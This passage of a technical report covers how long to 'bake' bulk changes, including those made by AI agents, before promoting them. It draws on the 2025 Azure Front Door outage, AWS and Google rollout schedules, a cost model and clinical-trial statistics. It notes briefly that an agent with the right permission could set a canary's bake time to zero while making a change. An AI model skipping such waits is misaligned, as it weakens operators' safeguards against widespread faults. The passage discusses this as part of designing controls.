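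Stripe's test clocks let a developer simulate the passage of time instead. The developer creates a clock, sets its starting date, attaches test customers and moves it forward. The clock then jumps from event to event:

1. Stripe finds the next date on which anything is due for those customers.
2. If that date is later than the target, the clock moves to the target and stops.
3. Otherwise, the clock moves to that date, Stripe carries out whatever is due, and the process returns to step 1.

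Stripe has to look for the next date again each time, because one event can create another. For example, a renewal on 1 April creates a draft invoice that becomes final an hour later. Each step runs the same billing code as a real renewal, and the whole jump takes a few seconds.

In the example, the company could set a clock to 2 March, apply the agent's edit to a test customer, and advance the clock to 1 April to read the draft invoice. Advancing it another hour would finalise the invoice and attempt payment. Simulating two of the company's yearly renewals would take no longer than this.

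Stripe's *API and advanced usage* lists several limits:

- Test clocks work only in a sandbox, a test environment separate from live accounts.
- Each simulation holds up to three customers with three subscriptions each, so copying all 200 canary accounts would take 67 simulations.
- A clock can advance by at most two billing periods at a time, and never backwards.
- Stripe doesn't collect bank debits while a clock is advancing.

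The last of these can make a broken setup look healthy. Suppose the company has set Stripe to cancel a subscription once every attempt to collect payment has failed. If a test customer's bank debit is going to fail, the subscription will still be active when the clock stops, because Stripe hasn't tried to collect the money yet.

Stripe's test clock also doesn't affect the software of the company using it. If that software suspends customers 30 days after an unpaid invoice, it will still wait 30 real days.

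The tool libfaketime can change the date for a single program without changing it for the whole computer. It loads a library that intercepts the program's requests for the time and returns a different time. The documentation distributed by Debian, a free operating system, suggests using it to investigate expired certificates and to test software for the year 2038, when the date will become too large for some older systems to store.

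The company could use libfaketime to run its suspension program as if it were 1 May. But unlike Stripe's clock, libfaketime doesn't carry out the events in between. The data would have no April invoice, so the program would find nothing overdue and suspend nobody. The company would first have to add an unpaid April invoice to a test account.

According to Debian's manual, the tool also fails with programs that have the system libraries built in and with some that run with administrator rights. Speeding up the clock may not work properly if the program starts other programs. Some programs bypass the tool and use today's date, and may pass the test for that reason, so it is worth having the program print the date it is using.

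### Azure Front Door's outage of 29 October 2025

Azure Front Door has servers at more than 210 locations around the world, which receive requests for customers' websites. When a customer changes a setting, Microsoft sends the change to all of these servers. In October 2025, this took 5 to 10 minutes and went through several stages, each with a health check and a wait of about a minute.

Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, describe how a server applied new settings:

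1. Its main process loaded them.
2. The worker processes, which handle visitors' requests, began using them for new requests.
3. The server reported success, which allowed the rollout to continue.
4. The main process cleared the old settings from memory.

The fault was in the fourth step, after the server had already reported success. Pingoru's *Rise Up incident* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's final review, which gives these times in UTC:

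- **15:35:** A series of valid customer changes, processed by two different versions of Microsoft's software, produces incompatible data.
- **15:36:** Servers in a test stage apply the data, and the health checks pass.
- **15:39:** Most of the network has the data.
- **15:41:** The delayed clean-up begins to crash servers, starting in the test stage.
- **15:43:** The protection system detects the crashes and blocks all further changes.
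- **15:45:** The crashes have spread to every site.
- **15:48:** Monitoring alerts engineers.

Servers crashed about five minutes after applying the data, but the rollout took only about three minutes to get from the test stage to most of the network. Waiting six minutes at the test stage would probably have contained the fault there.

InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* quotes Microsoft's early explanation that a software defect let the change bypass the safety checks. According to the final review, though, the data went through the checks and passed because it hadn't yet caused any problem.

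The copy kept for automatic rollback also contained the faulty data. The system saved its current settings as "last known good" after a successful rollout, and it had already saved the faulty data this way before the first crash. For stability, engineers removed the bad settings from the latest copy by hand instead of going back to an older one. They began deploying the corrected copy at 17:40, two hours after the crashes began.

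Recovery was slow because another defect had caused servers to discard their stored settings. The servers had to rebuild the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers, which took about 4.5 hours (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *Azure Front Door*). Service was back to normal at 00:05, 8 hours and 24 minutes after the failures began. The outage disrupted Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of customers' websites.

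The backup an agent uses to undo its changes can be corrupted in the same way. If the company saves only the latest version of each account that passed its checks, the wrong billing fields will replace the right ones in the backup at 10:10 on 2 March. The company should keep the original values until the first invoices have gone out. Microsoft now runs a separate copy of Front Door for some of its own critical services. That copy uses day-old settings, so faults have a day to appear before the settings reach those services.

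### How Microsoft brought the crash forward

Microsoft's main fix was to make servers finish processing new settings, including the clean-up, before they report success. Tiwari and colleagues say faults caused by incompatible data now show up within 10 seconds at every stage, compared with about five minutes in the outage.

Microsoft also added an isolated process called the Food Taster to every server, which loads new settings before the main process does. The Food Taster handles no customer traffic, so if it crashes, the server rejects the settings and keeps working. In a drill in January 2026, engineers sent out deliberately faulty settings. The Food Taster crashed as planned, the system stopped the update in about five seconds, and customers noticed nothing.

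While engineers were building the Food Taster, Microsoft relied partly on waiting. It blocked customers' changes until 5 November and used the pause to add stages and longer bake times to the rollout, so that a change took longer to reach every site, about 45 minutes. This also slowed the removal of outdated pages from the network's caches. Mustafaev (2026), a customer, asked on Microsoft's forum in February whether to switch to Amazon's equivalent service.

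By March 2026, with the Food Taster on every server, rollout time had fallen to about 20 minutes, and the global edition of Microsoft's *Azure Front Door frequently asked questions (FAQ)* gave the same figure that spring. The more recent China edition gives up to 15 minutes, or 10 for clearing cached pages. That is still slower than before the outage, but three times as fast as in the weeks after it. Faster detection probably made most of the extra waiting unnecessary.

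The Food Taster receives no requests from visitors, so it could miss a fault that needs both new settings and a particular kind of request. That fault could crash a worker process later.

### What simulations leave out

A simulation covers only the systems the operator controls. The company can simulate its own April invoice run, but not a bank refusing a payment or a customer's accountant rejecting an invoice with the wrong department code. Stripe can send made-up notifications to test how a company's software responds, but these don't correspond to real subscriptions, so they don't test a subscription from start to finish.

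Invented test data is usually too tidy. A new test customer has a current price plan and every field filled in, while a real one may have a discount from 2017 and two changes of address. The Front Door fault could appear only for customers with a history of changes, because it arose when two versions of the software handled a customer's changes in sequence. Microsoft's tests before the release didn't cover every feature across versions. The company has since been working on wider tests, including programs that automatically generate unusual combinations of settings.

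Copying real accounts into the test environment helps, but the copies may contain personal data, and someone has to make sure the test can't email or charge real customers.

Stripe's regular scheduler searches its database for subscriptions that are due, but skips those attached to a test clock. A simulated renewal therefore tests the billing code but not whether the scheduler would have started the renewal. In a company's own systems, a program running under libfaketime may get the date 1 May from its own clock and 2 March from the database, and fail for a reason that would never occur in normal use.

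Simulations also tend to run one event at a time, whereas real triggers can occur together. On 30 September 2026, a temporary pause on updates to Azure's network gateways expired. Many gateways then updated and restarted within a short period and requested their settings from the same regional services. Microsoft said that an earlier change had slowed those services and that the combined load overwhelmed them. Testing one gateway would not have shown this. Similarly, the example company's simulation issued three invoices, but the company will issue 20,000 on the morning of 1 April.

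## Bake times that large operators use

Simulations don't catch every fault, so an operator still has to decide how long to bake a change. Amazon published an unusually detailed schedule for AWS in a 2020 article by the engineer Clare Liguori. AWS still lists the article on Liguori's author page. A newer account, from 2025, describes some changes but doesn't give bake times in hours.

### Amazon's schedule

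AWS runs its services in separate regions around the world, each with several availability zones, which are groups of data centres. There were 24 regions and 76 zones when Liguori wrote. Changing one zone at a time would carry the least risk, but a change could take weeks to reach every customer. AWS therefore groups the regions into waves. In Liguori's example:

1. The first wave is one region with few requests, so a bad change affects few customers.
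2. The second is one busy region, where customers will probably use all of the new code.
3. The third covers three regions.
4. The fourth covers up to 12.
5. The fifth covers the rest.

Every wave starts with a single machine or a similarly small unit, which typically handles at most 10% of the requests in its region or zone. A typical pipeline waits at least one hour after each of these initial stages, at least 12 hours after the first wave, and at least two to four hours after each later wave.

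The waits between the five waves total 18 to 24 hours, but the one-machine stages, extra waits for individual zones, and nights and weekends extend the whole rollout to four or five business days. Liguori calls these defaults conservative and explains that nobody actively watches most rollouts. Rollouts of larger and more critical services take longer.

In InfoQ's *Clare Liguori on Automating Safe and “Hands-Off” Deployments at AWS*, Liguori says changes often set off alarms 30 minutes or an hour after a deployment. The one-hour wait is barely long enough to catch the slower alarms.

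The longest wait comes early because it protects the most customers then. Suppose a fault takes ten hours to appear and the deployments themselves take no time. With waits of 12, 3, 3 and 3 hours, only one region has the change when the fault appears. With the same waits in reverse order, 17 of the 24 regions have it, although both rollouts take 21 hours.

Amazon's pipelines also wait for a minimum number of requests, such as 100 requests to create something, because quiet hours provide little evidence. This matters most in the first region, which has little traffic. A hundred requests would almost certainly expose a fault that breaks one request in 20, but would have about a 90% chance of missing a fault that breaks one in 1,000.

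Amazon S3 still waits longest in its first region. George Lewis of S3 describes the current order in a talk that Kazuya transcribes in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. After the first region, a change goes to US East 1, the largest, then to four more regions, and then to all the others in parallel. S3 used to have six or seven of these later stages, but better testing before release let it cut them to two. So Amazon saved time at the end of the rollout, when it already had most of the evidence about the change.

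Lewis also explains why US East 1 comes so early. Its average request is over one megabyte, compared with about 250 kilobytes in newer regions, and it has the widest range of customer behaviour. The same software can therefore run out of network capacity in one region and processing power in another, which a long bake in a single region wouldn't reveal.

### Fridays and urgent fixes

Amazon's pipelines normally start deployments only when an engineer could respond quickly, which excludes nights, weekends and office holidays. Many teams also exclude Fridays and late afternoons, because a problem that takes hours to surface would reach the on-call engineer at night or on a Saturday. However, changes pile up while deployments are paused, and a larger batch is more likely to contain a bad one.

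The closed hours make some bakes much longer. If a change finishes in the first region at noon on a Thursday and the team doesn't deploy on Fridays, the next wave starts on Monday at 09:00, after 93 hours instead of 12. For software that people use mainly at work, though, more than half of those hours fall on the weekend, when use is low.

A security fix may be too urgent for a five-day rollout. Amazon lets a team shorten the bake, but the organisation's Principal Engineers, who are very experienced developers, must closely review the change, its urgency and its risk. The change still goes through every stage, while the team limits what else is in the pipeline and watches the rollout directly. Liguori describes such cases as extremely rare.

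Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* advises companies to decide in advance who can approve a faster rollout and under what conditions. Microsoft can send a change to all of Azure at once if a vulnerability is critical enough. Normally, though, it sets Azure's bake times through central policies, so developers can't skip them even if they feel sure that a change is harmless. Agents can be just as sure, so it would be sensible to prevent them from skipping bake times too.

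### Shorter and longer waits elsewhere

Amazon offers its customers much shorter bakes than it uses itself. For ECS, its service for running software in containers, AWS's *CanaryConfiguration* gives a default bake of 10 minutes and a maximum of 24 hours. By default, the canary receives 5% of the traffic. When the bake ends, ECS moves the remaining traffic to the new version, with no second stage to catch a slower fault.

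ECS also accepts a bake time of zero. The setting is part of the request that updates the service, so an agent with permission to send it could remove the wait while making the change.

DoiT, a cloud consultancy, reports that Google's equivalent for managing clusters of machines, Google Kubernetes Engine, lets customers enforce a far longer soak of up to 30 days between one group of clusters and the next.

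Azure Front Door rolls out different kinds of change on different schedules. According to Tiwari and colleagues, new versions of its software roll out over about two to three weeks. Security data, such as lists of malicious addresses, changes daily and bakes for over 12 hours. Customers' settings used to take only 5 to 10 minutes to roll out, because customers expect that speed.

Risk alone doesn't explain these differences. Customers' settings had the shortest rollout, but they led to both of Front Door's outages in October 2025. Security data can have a shorter bake than software partly because it is the same for every customer, so Microsoft can check it immediately. It would also lose much of its value if it arrived three weeks late.

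Microsoft advises its customers to measure bake times "in hours and days rather than minutes" and, unlike Amazon, to lengthen them for each successive group, to take in more time zones and patterns of use. Lengthening them makes sense if the first group is a company's own staff, who may never do what customers do. But a long wait near the end protects only the people who don't yet have the change. Amazon gets much of the same variety of use by choosing a busy region for its second wave.

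Google Cloud says its rollouts typically take one week. It uses the same process for software, settings, database schemas and access control lists, which include some of the things an agent might change in bulk. Each new wave of a rollout can start only during the responsible team's business hours, though a wave already under way can continue into the night or weekend.

Besides comparing the canary with a control, Google groups customers with similar workloads and raises an alarm if one group departs from its normal pattern, even if the overall figures look fine. In the example of the 20,000 accounts, this could reveal a fault that affects only the 100 customers who pay by bank transfer.

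### What each wait could reach

The table applies the earlier formulas for caches and scheduled jobs to these waits and four common triggers. The calculations use a 30-day month and a 90-day certificate that renews with 30 days left.

| Wait | Share of one-day cached copies tested | Chance that a weekly job runs | Chance that a monthly invoice goes out | Chance that a 90-day certificate is due for renewal |
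|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes (ECS default) | 0.7% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 hour (Amazon, one machine) | 4% | 0.6% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 2 to 4 hours (Amazon, later waves) | 8% to 17% | 1% to 2% | 0.3% to 0.6% | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| 12 hours (Amazon, first wave; minimum for Front Door security data) | 50% | 7% | 2% | 0.8% |
| 24 hours (ECS maximum) | 100% | 14% | 3% | 2% |
| 4 to 5 business days (Amazon, whole rollout) | 100% | 57% to 100% | 13% to 23% | 7% to 12% |
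| 1 week (Google Cloud, whole rollout) | 100% | 100% | 23% | 12% |
| 2 to 3 weeks (Front Door software, whole rollout) | 100% | 100% | 47% to 70% | 23% to 35% |
| 30 days (Google Kubernetes Engine maximum) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The last column is about the renewal attempt, but the website fails at least 30 days after the renewal job breaks, so only the longest wait in the table lasts until the earliest possible expiry.

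The rows for whole rollouts make the protection look greater than it is, because only the wait before promotion protects everything that comes after it. If a weekly job fails on the fourth day of Amazon's rollout, the pipeline can still protect the last few regions, but most of the others may already have the change.

These schedules are good at catching faults that ordinary traffic triggers within a few hours. Liguori cites slow alarms and quiet periods as reasons to wait, and Microsoft cites the daily cycle of office workers and gamers. Neither company ties its waits to billing dates or certificate renewals. That is reasonable for most software releases, because an operator can usually restore the old version if a problem appears later. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that some bugs stay hidden for the whole two to three weeks and appear only when a particular combination of traffic or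 settings triggers them.

Suppose the company in the example uses Amazon's schedule and treats its 200 accounts as the first wave. The 12-hour wait ends before the nightly deletion job, but the company doesn't promote changes at night, so only the 200 accounts have the new retention rule when the job runs. The company has changed all 20,000 accounts by about 9 March, more than three weeks before the quarterly report and the first invoices.

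Besides using a bake, S3's engineers assume that every update to a server that stores customers' files will fail. Before each update, their system checks that S3 could rebuild everything on that server from other servers. In one availability zone, deployments that needed an operator to step in fell from 478 in 2022 to under 10 in 2025, after S3 introduced this kind of planning and automated the checks. A company could likewise block a bulk edit until it has saved the old values and tested restoring them.

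### No published bake time for agents' actions

As of December 2026, no large operator appears to have published a bake time for changes that agents make. The available guidance recommends canaries and approvals but doesn't specify how many hours to wait. Meta's *Trust but canary* (2026), an introduction to a podcast about how the company changes its settings safely, says AI makes developers faster and so increases the need for safeguards.

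Google's *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, comes closest to addressing the question. It predicts that traditional soak times "will become bottlenecks" as AI increases the number of changes in site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping large services running. It proposes rollouts that adapt their pace to automated health checks. This could save a lot of time with faults that produce symptoms quickly, but if a fault shows up only when an invoice goes out, the rollout would still have to wait for the invoice.

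Google's AI Operator, an agent that responds to alerts, waits for a "predefined period" after trying a fix to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again if it doesn't. This is easier than baking a bulk change because the problem is already visible and the signal to watch is known, but the fix could still cause a different problem a month later.

Google relies more on controls that work before or during the action. Any system its agents use must support a dry run, which predicts what an action would do without doing it. A person approves critical operations, while the agent can handle minor incidents alone. Actions that look riskier than usual automatically go to a person. Engineers also have a "red button" that pauses everything agents are doing. For a bulk edit that takes two minutes, the dry run and the approval are probably more useful than the button.

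Research papers give similar advice. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* recommends that an agent run a canary and validate the result before widening a change. It also recommends that tests of agents specify how quickly a rollback must happen. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* suggests that requiring approval may be more appropriate than a live canary when an agent can modify records. It also recommends recording when each canary starts and ends, which would give operators some data for choosing a bake time.

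AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* recommends a staged rollout for each new version of an agent, with limits on errors such as choosing the wrong tool, and a rollback within minutes if the agent exceeds them. This guidance covers releasing agents, though it can be mistaken for guidance on their actions. The rollback restores the previous version of the agent, but if the faulty version had already entered wrong billing data in 20,000 accounts, those errors would remain.

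## Calculating a bake time

An operator can also calculate a bake time by comparing the likely savings from another hour of watching with its cost. The following model is a simplified illustration with invented dollar figures.

### What another hour is worth

Suppose a company has made a change to a canary and the immediate checks have passed. The model needs four quantities:

- p is the chance that the change contains a delayed fault.
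- F(T) is the chance that someone notices such a fault in the canary within T hours.
- L is the extra loss if the company promotes the change with the fault still hidden.
- c is the cost of each hour of waiting.

L leaves out the damage to the canary accounts themselves, because a longer wait doesn't prevent it. If the company waits T hours and then promotes:

expected cost = p(1 − F(T))L + cT

The first term is the risk that remains at promotion, and the second is the cost of waiting. The second term is slightly too high because a company that finds a fault early stops waiting, but the overestimate hardly matters when p is small.

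One more hour reduces the first term by about p·f(T)·L, where f is the rate at which F rises, and adds c to the second. Waiting therefore pays as long as:

p·f(T)·L > c

To get a number of hours, the company has to assume something about how long faults stay hidden. The simplest assumption is that a hidden fault is equally likely to appear in any hour, however long it has been there already. The delays then follow an exponential distribution. If their mean is m hours, F(T) = 1 − e^(−T/m) and f(T) = e^(−T/m)/m. The best wait, T*, is the point where the gain from another hour has fallen to its cost:

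pL·e^(−T*/m)/m = c

T* = m·ln(pL/(cm))

If pL is no larger than cm, even the first hour costs more than it saves, and the best wait is zero.

Suppose p is 2%, c is $50, m is 10 hours and L is $500,000, which could be 1,000 wrongly billed customers at $500 each. Then pL is $10,000, cm is $500, and T* is 10 × ln 20, or about 30 hours. Promoting at once has an expected cost of $10,000. Waiting 30 hours reduces this to about $2,000, made up of $1,500 for the wait and $500 of remaining risk. If nothing goes wrong in those 30 hours, the chance that the change contains a fault falls from 2% to about 0.1%.

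A tenfold larger loss adds only 23 hours (10 × ln 10) to the best wait. After 30 hours, 95% of faults have appeared, and nine tenths of the remainder appear in each further 23 hours. A tenfold larger p also adds 23 hours, so a company that misjudges either the loss or p by a factor of ten will set its bake time about a day too long or too short.

### When faults are slow

The mean delay has a less intuitive effect. The table keeps the other numbers the same.

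| Mean delay | Best wait | Faults still hidden at promotion | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 hours | 0.5% | $300 |
| 10 hours | 30 hours | 5% | $2,000 |
| 50 hours | 69 hours | 25% | $6,000 |
| 100 hours | 69 hours | 50% | $8,500 |
| 200 hours or more | none | 100% | $10,000 |

The best wait is longest, at 74 hours, when the mean delay is also 74 hours. With longer mean delays, the best wait gets shorter because each hour of watching is less likely to reveal a fault, and it falls to zero when the mean delay reaches 200 hours. The company still expects to lose $10,000 at that point, so a best wait of zero doesn't mean that the change is safe.

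When faults are slow to appear, the company will usually do better to reduce L or m than to wait. Suppose it saves the old billing values before the edit, which cuts the cost of a hidden fault from $500,000 to $20,000. Then pL is $400. Even with a mean delay of 10 hours, the company should promote at once, at an expected cost of $400 compared with $2,000 for the 30-hour bake. Saving the values is worthwhile if it costs less than $1,600.

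### Waiting for an invoice

Billing faults appear when invoices go out, so their timing doesn't follow an exponential distribution. Suppose the canary contains one wrongly billed account, whose next invoice is equally likely to go out at any time in the next 720 hours. F(T) is then T/720, and each hour of waiting is worth the same amount, $10,000/720, or about $14.

Each hour of waiting gains the company at least as much as the hour before, so it should wait either for the whole cycle or not at all.

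| Wait | Expected cost at $50 an hour | Expected cost at $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Half the month | $23,000 | $6,800 |
| Whole month | $36,000 | $3,600 |

If waiting costs $50 an hour, the best choice is not to wait at all, but at $5 an hour it is to wait the full month. A one-week wait at $50 an hour costs $8,400 and removes only about $2,300 of risk.

A compromise can make sense if the canary contains several wrong invoices, because the company only needs to see the first one. With ten wrong accounts and the same L, the best wait at $50 an hour is about 77 hours, which gives a 68% chance of catching the fault.

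If all the invoices go out on 1 April, F(T) stays at zero until that date and then jumps to one. On 2 March the invoice run is 720 hours away, so waiting for it would cost $36,000 at $50 an hour, which isn't worth it. Waiting becomes worthwhile if the canary starts within 200 hours of the run, when it would cost at most $10,000. Watching a canary from 25 March until the run would cost $8,400.

The hour-by-hour rule doesn't work when failures would all appear on the same date. At $5 an hour, waiting from 2 March until the invoice run on 1 April costs $3,600, and the company should wait. The rule would end the wait immediately, because the company learns nothing in any single hour before the run. Giving up on 31 March would be even worse, since the company would have paid for 29 days and learned nothing. The company instead has to compare the total cost of waiting until the date with the total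 cost of not waiting.

### The same problem in software testing

Developers face a similar decision when they choose how long to test a program before releasing it. According to Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, Goel and Okumoto were the first to formulate and solve this problem for software reliability. They published their solution in 1980. Their model assumes that testing finds many faults at first and fewer as time goes on, and it gives the best release time as:

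T* = (1/b)·ln(ab(c₂ − c₁)/c₃)

Each symbol has a counterpart in the bake model.

| Software testing | Bake |
|---|---|
| a, the expected number of faults | p |
| b, the rate at which testing finds each fault | 1/m |
| c₂ − c₁, the extra cost of fixing a fault after release | L |
| c₃, the cost of testing per unit of time | c |

Putting the right-hand column into the formula gives m·ln(pL/(cm)) again. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, explain that c₃ can include the cost of a late delivery. If testing or delay is expensive enough, the best testing time is zero. If faults after release cost far more than the system is worth, the best choice is never to release it. A company normally stops a bake at the first serious failure, but software testers fix each fault and carry on, so *a* can run into the hundreds.

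The formula works less well when a and b have to be estimated during testing. Nagaraju and Fiondella tried it on the record of a project in which testers found 397 faults. They refitted the model every 500 time units, as a team would have to do in practice. Following the formula, they would first have released at 30,500 units, which would have cost about 21% more than releasing at the best moment, 79,397 units. Waiting until 20 more updates also supported release would have cut the excess to about 5%. These figures assume that testers found every fault, which the researchers consider unlikely.

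For a bake, this suggests not promoting a change the first time the formula allows it, especially if the company has only recently started collecting data.

*Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning* (Pritchard, Nagaraju and Fiondella, 2022) extends the problem to rollouts with several stages. Its example has 50 testers, a first stage of 1,000 users and a full release to 10,000. The paper assumes that 20 times as many people find defects 20 times as fast, so a larger stage shortens the wait but exposes more users to each failure. In the bake model, a canary 20 times as large would cut the mean delay from 10 hours to half an hour and the best wait from 30 hours to three. These reductions apply only to faults that depend on use, not to those triggered by a date.

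Pritchard and colleagues also tested a program that learned, as defects came in, when to move to the next stage. Its delivery times averaged about 2.7 times those of the best fixed waits, and its downtime about 2.8 times. The comparison favors the fixed waits, because the researchers chose them after seeing all the data.

A rollout can also expand whenever the measured risk is low enough, instead of waiting a fixed time. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes one such method. In a test where both groups had the same version, so there was no fault to find, it reached full rollout in 52 hours on average, compared with 63 to 67 hours on fixed schedules. But such a rollout would expand just as quickly if the new version had a billing fault that didn't show up until the first invoice.

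### Patients watched for part of the time

So far the company has changed its whole canary at once. If it adds accounts every day instead, it will have watched some for weeks and others for only hours, and it needs a way to combine those observations. Cancer researchers have the same problem with side effects that appear late.

An early drug trial looks for the highest dose with an acceptable rate of severe side effects. After radiotherapy, such effects can take six months or more to appear. If doctors followed every patient for the full period before treating the next, a trial could take many years. *Sequential designs for phase I clinical trials with late-onset toxicities* (Cheung and Chappell, 2000) proposed the time-to-event continual reassessment method, or TITE-CRM, which lets new patients join while doctors are still following earlier ones.

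van Werkhoven, Hinsley and colleagues (2020), in *Practicalities in running early-phase trials using the time-to-event continual reassessment method*, set out how it works:

1. The researchers choose an observation window of T days, long enough to include late side effects.
2. A patient who has gone u days without a severe side effect counts as u/T of an observation.
3. A patient who has had one counts as a full observation immediately.
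4. A statistical model uses the weighted results to estimate the risk at each dose, and this determines the next patient's dose.

If r is the risk of a side effect over a window of T days, a patient who has finished the window without one contributes a factor of 1 − r to the calculation. A patient who is u days in and has had no side effect so far contributes 1 − r·u/T, which is closer to 1 and so changes the estimate less.

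Suppose ten patients have taken the same dose. One has had a severe side effect, three have finished the window without one, and six are halfway through. Counting all ten equally gives a risk of 10%, which is too low because the six could still become ill. Counting only the four with a final result gives 25%. That is too high, because a side effect counts on the day it happens but a clean result counts only at the end of the window. With the weights, there are 1 + 3 + 6 × ½ = 7 observations, and the risk is about one in seven, or 14%. (The full calculation gives a slightly higher figure.)

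TITE-CRM can save a lot of time. A pancreatic cancer trial that used it took 75 weeks, but would have taken 162 with the same number of patients and full follow-up before each decision (Yin, Mander and colleagues, 2024, *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*).

The same weights work for a canary if billing dates are spread evenly over 30 days. After six days, 200 accounts count as 200 × 6/30 = 40 observations, which is about the number of invoices that have gone out. If none is wrong, the company can be 95% confident that its rule is wrong for fewer than about 7% of accounts. Once all 200 invoices have gone out without an error, the limit falls to 1.5%.

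### When the weights mislead

If every invoice goes out on 1 April, the weights are badly wrong. After 29 days the 200 accounts would count as 193 observations, although the company hasn't seen a single invoice.

Van Werkhoven and colleagues consider the weight u/T reasonable if the risk is roughly constant over the window or if little is known about its timing. More generally, the right weight is the share of faults that would have appeared by day u, which is F(u) from the cost model. One lung cancer trial with a one-year window used a similar weight. Its researchers expected about half of the severe side effects in the first three months, so a patient who had completed three months counted as half an observation, rather than the quarter that u/T would give.

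Weighting each period equally can also be too cautious. *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities* (Barnett, Boix and colleagues, 2022) compared eight trial designs in simulations with three cycles of treatment. The risk of severe side effects fell by two thirds from each cycle to the next, so at the target dose about 77% of them came in the first cycle. The standard weights still counted a first cycle without any as only a third of an observation. A similar mistake with a canary would waste time but wouldn't put more accounts at risk.

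In *Practical modifications to the time-to-event continual reassessment method*, Polley (2011) found that when side effects appear late and patients are recruited quickly, TITE-CRM raises doses too aggressively and exposes a considerable number of patients to toxic doses. An agent can change accounts far faster than any hospital can recruit patients. If a fault takes ten days to appear and an agent extends the change to 1,000 accounts a day, the agent will have changed 10,000 accounts before the first one fails.

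Polley's remedy is to pause recruitment when too many patients are still early in their follow-up. Pausing made the simulated trials much safer. A company could similarly cap the number of accounts still within their bake time.

van Werkhoven and colleagues give a simple test for whether a pause is worthwhile. Work out the decision if every unfinished patient goes on to have a severe side effect, and again if none does. If the decision is the same in both cases, there is no reason to wait. Suppose a company will abandon a change after three wrong invoices in a canary of 200. Once 198 have gone out correctly, the last two can't change the outcome, so it can promote the change without waiting for them.

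Researchers seldom have the data to check their weights. Yin and colleagues reviewed 61 trials that used TITE-CRM or a close variant. In about 54% of them, the researchers assumed that a side effect was equally likely at any time in the window, and in 57% they did not report when the side effects occurred. The trials that did report timing usually had too few side effects to test the assumption.

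### Where the numbers come from

Brooker suggests basing the wait partly on data about how long it takes to detect and react to real problems, and partly on what customers expect and what the operator has promised them. The first is F, and the second affects both L and c.

L is often the easiest to estimate. The company can multiply the number of accounts a fault might affect by the cost of correcting one, then add refunds, lost customers and staff time. It should use the cost at the time the fault is likely to appear, which for a deletion may be after the recovery window has closed.

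c is more than the wages of whoever is watching. KL, Korenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*, explain that a deployment cannot wait indefinitely because others are queued behind it, an engineer is waiting, and other systems are changing in the meantime. False alarms add to the cost, since each one pauses or reverses a good change and lengthens the queue. Over a year, Meta reduced the false-positive rate of its deployment checks from 12.1% to 2.7%. For agents, c also includes the value of finishing sooner, which is harder to price.

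Better monitoring raises F without a longer wait. Before changing a health check, Meta's engineers can replay the new version against 30 days of stored measurements, including known incidents, to see what it would have caught. But 30 days of data can't show whether the check would catch a fault that takes 60 days to build up.

p is hard to estimate because delayed faults are rare. If none of a company's last 50 bulk changes failed late, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Rates from changes made by people may not apply to agents either.

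The company doesn't have to estimate p and F separately, because only their product affects the choice of T. That product is the share of all changes in which a fault has appeared by time T. Suppose the company has records of 500 similar changes. Faults appeared in six of them within 10 hours, in three more between 10 and 30 hours, and in one between 30 and 60 hours.

- Extending the bake from 10 to 30 hours would save 3/500 × $500,000 = $3,000 per change and cost $1,000.
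- Extending it from 30 to 60 hours would save $1,000 and cost $1,500.

The company should therefore stop at about 30 hours. The second result is fragile, because two faults between 30 and 60 hours instead of one would have reversed it.

### Why past incidents make delays look short

Estimating F from the time between each change and its failure in past incidents makes delays look shorter than they are, because the slowest failures haven't happened yet.

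Epidemiologists have the same problem when they measure incubation periods, the time from infection to symptoms. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park et al., 2024) calls it right truncation. Doctors usually learn of an infection only once the patient has symptoms, so data collected during an outbreak leave out recently infected people with long incubation periods. The bias is worse while cases are rising, because a larger share of the infections are recent.

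The effect can be large. Suppose a company has used agents to make bulk changes at a steady rate for 90 days, and that the delay before a fault appears is exponentially distributed with an average of 60 days. Only 48% of the faults made so far will have appeared, with an average delay of 23 days. If the company has instead doubled its number of changes every month, only 35% will have appeared, with an average delay of 19 days. Anyone who calculated F from these incidents would think that faults appear about three times as fast as they do.

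Charniga and colleagues recommend starting with the infections from a given period and following them forward, rather than working backwards from the people who fell ill. A company can do this more easily than a doctor because it has a log of every change, including those that haven't failed. To estimate how many changes fail within 60 days, it should either count only changes at least 60 days old or use Kaplan–Meier, a standard statistical method that also includes newer changes, counting each for as long as the company has watched it.

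Programs that predict which parts of a codebase contain bugs have a similar weakness. New code often looks clean only because nobody has found its bugs yet, and finding them can take several releases. *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction* (2021), a study of 19 open-source projects, points out that this error makes faulty code pass for clean, never the reverse. *On the Need of Removing Last Releases of Data* (2020) found that leaving out the most recent releases made the predictions significantly more accurate.

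Charniga and colleagues report that even the correction they recommend performed poorly in simulations with very rapid growth and long delays. A company that has just begun to use agents heavily could easily face both conditions.

Fitting a curve to the data and extending it doesn't solve the problem. In *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, Huynh (2026) fitted a standard curve to 14 days of failures from an IBM project. The curve rose faster and faster over those 14 days, but when extended to 21 days, it began to level off midway through day 15, just after the data ended. The levelling-off came from the formula Huynh had chosen, not from any observed failure. A company that fits a curve to 90 days of incidents could likewise conclude that almost every fault appears within 90 days, whether or not that is true.

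Records also omit late failures that nobody connected with a change. If a company's deployment system logs only the alarms that go off during the bake, the longest delay it records cannot exceed the bake time.

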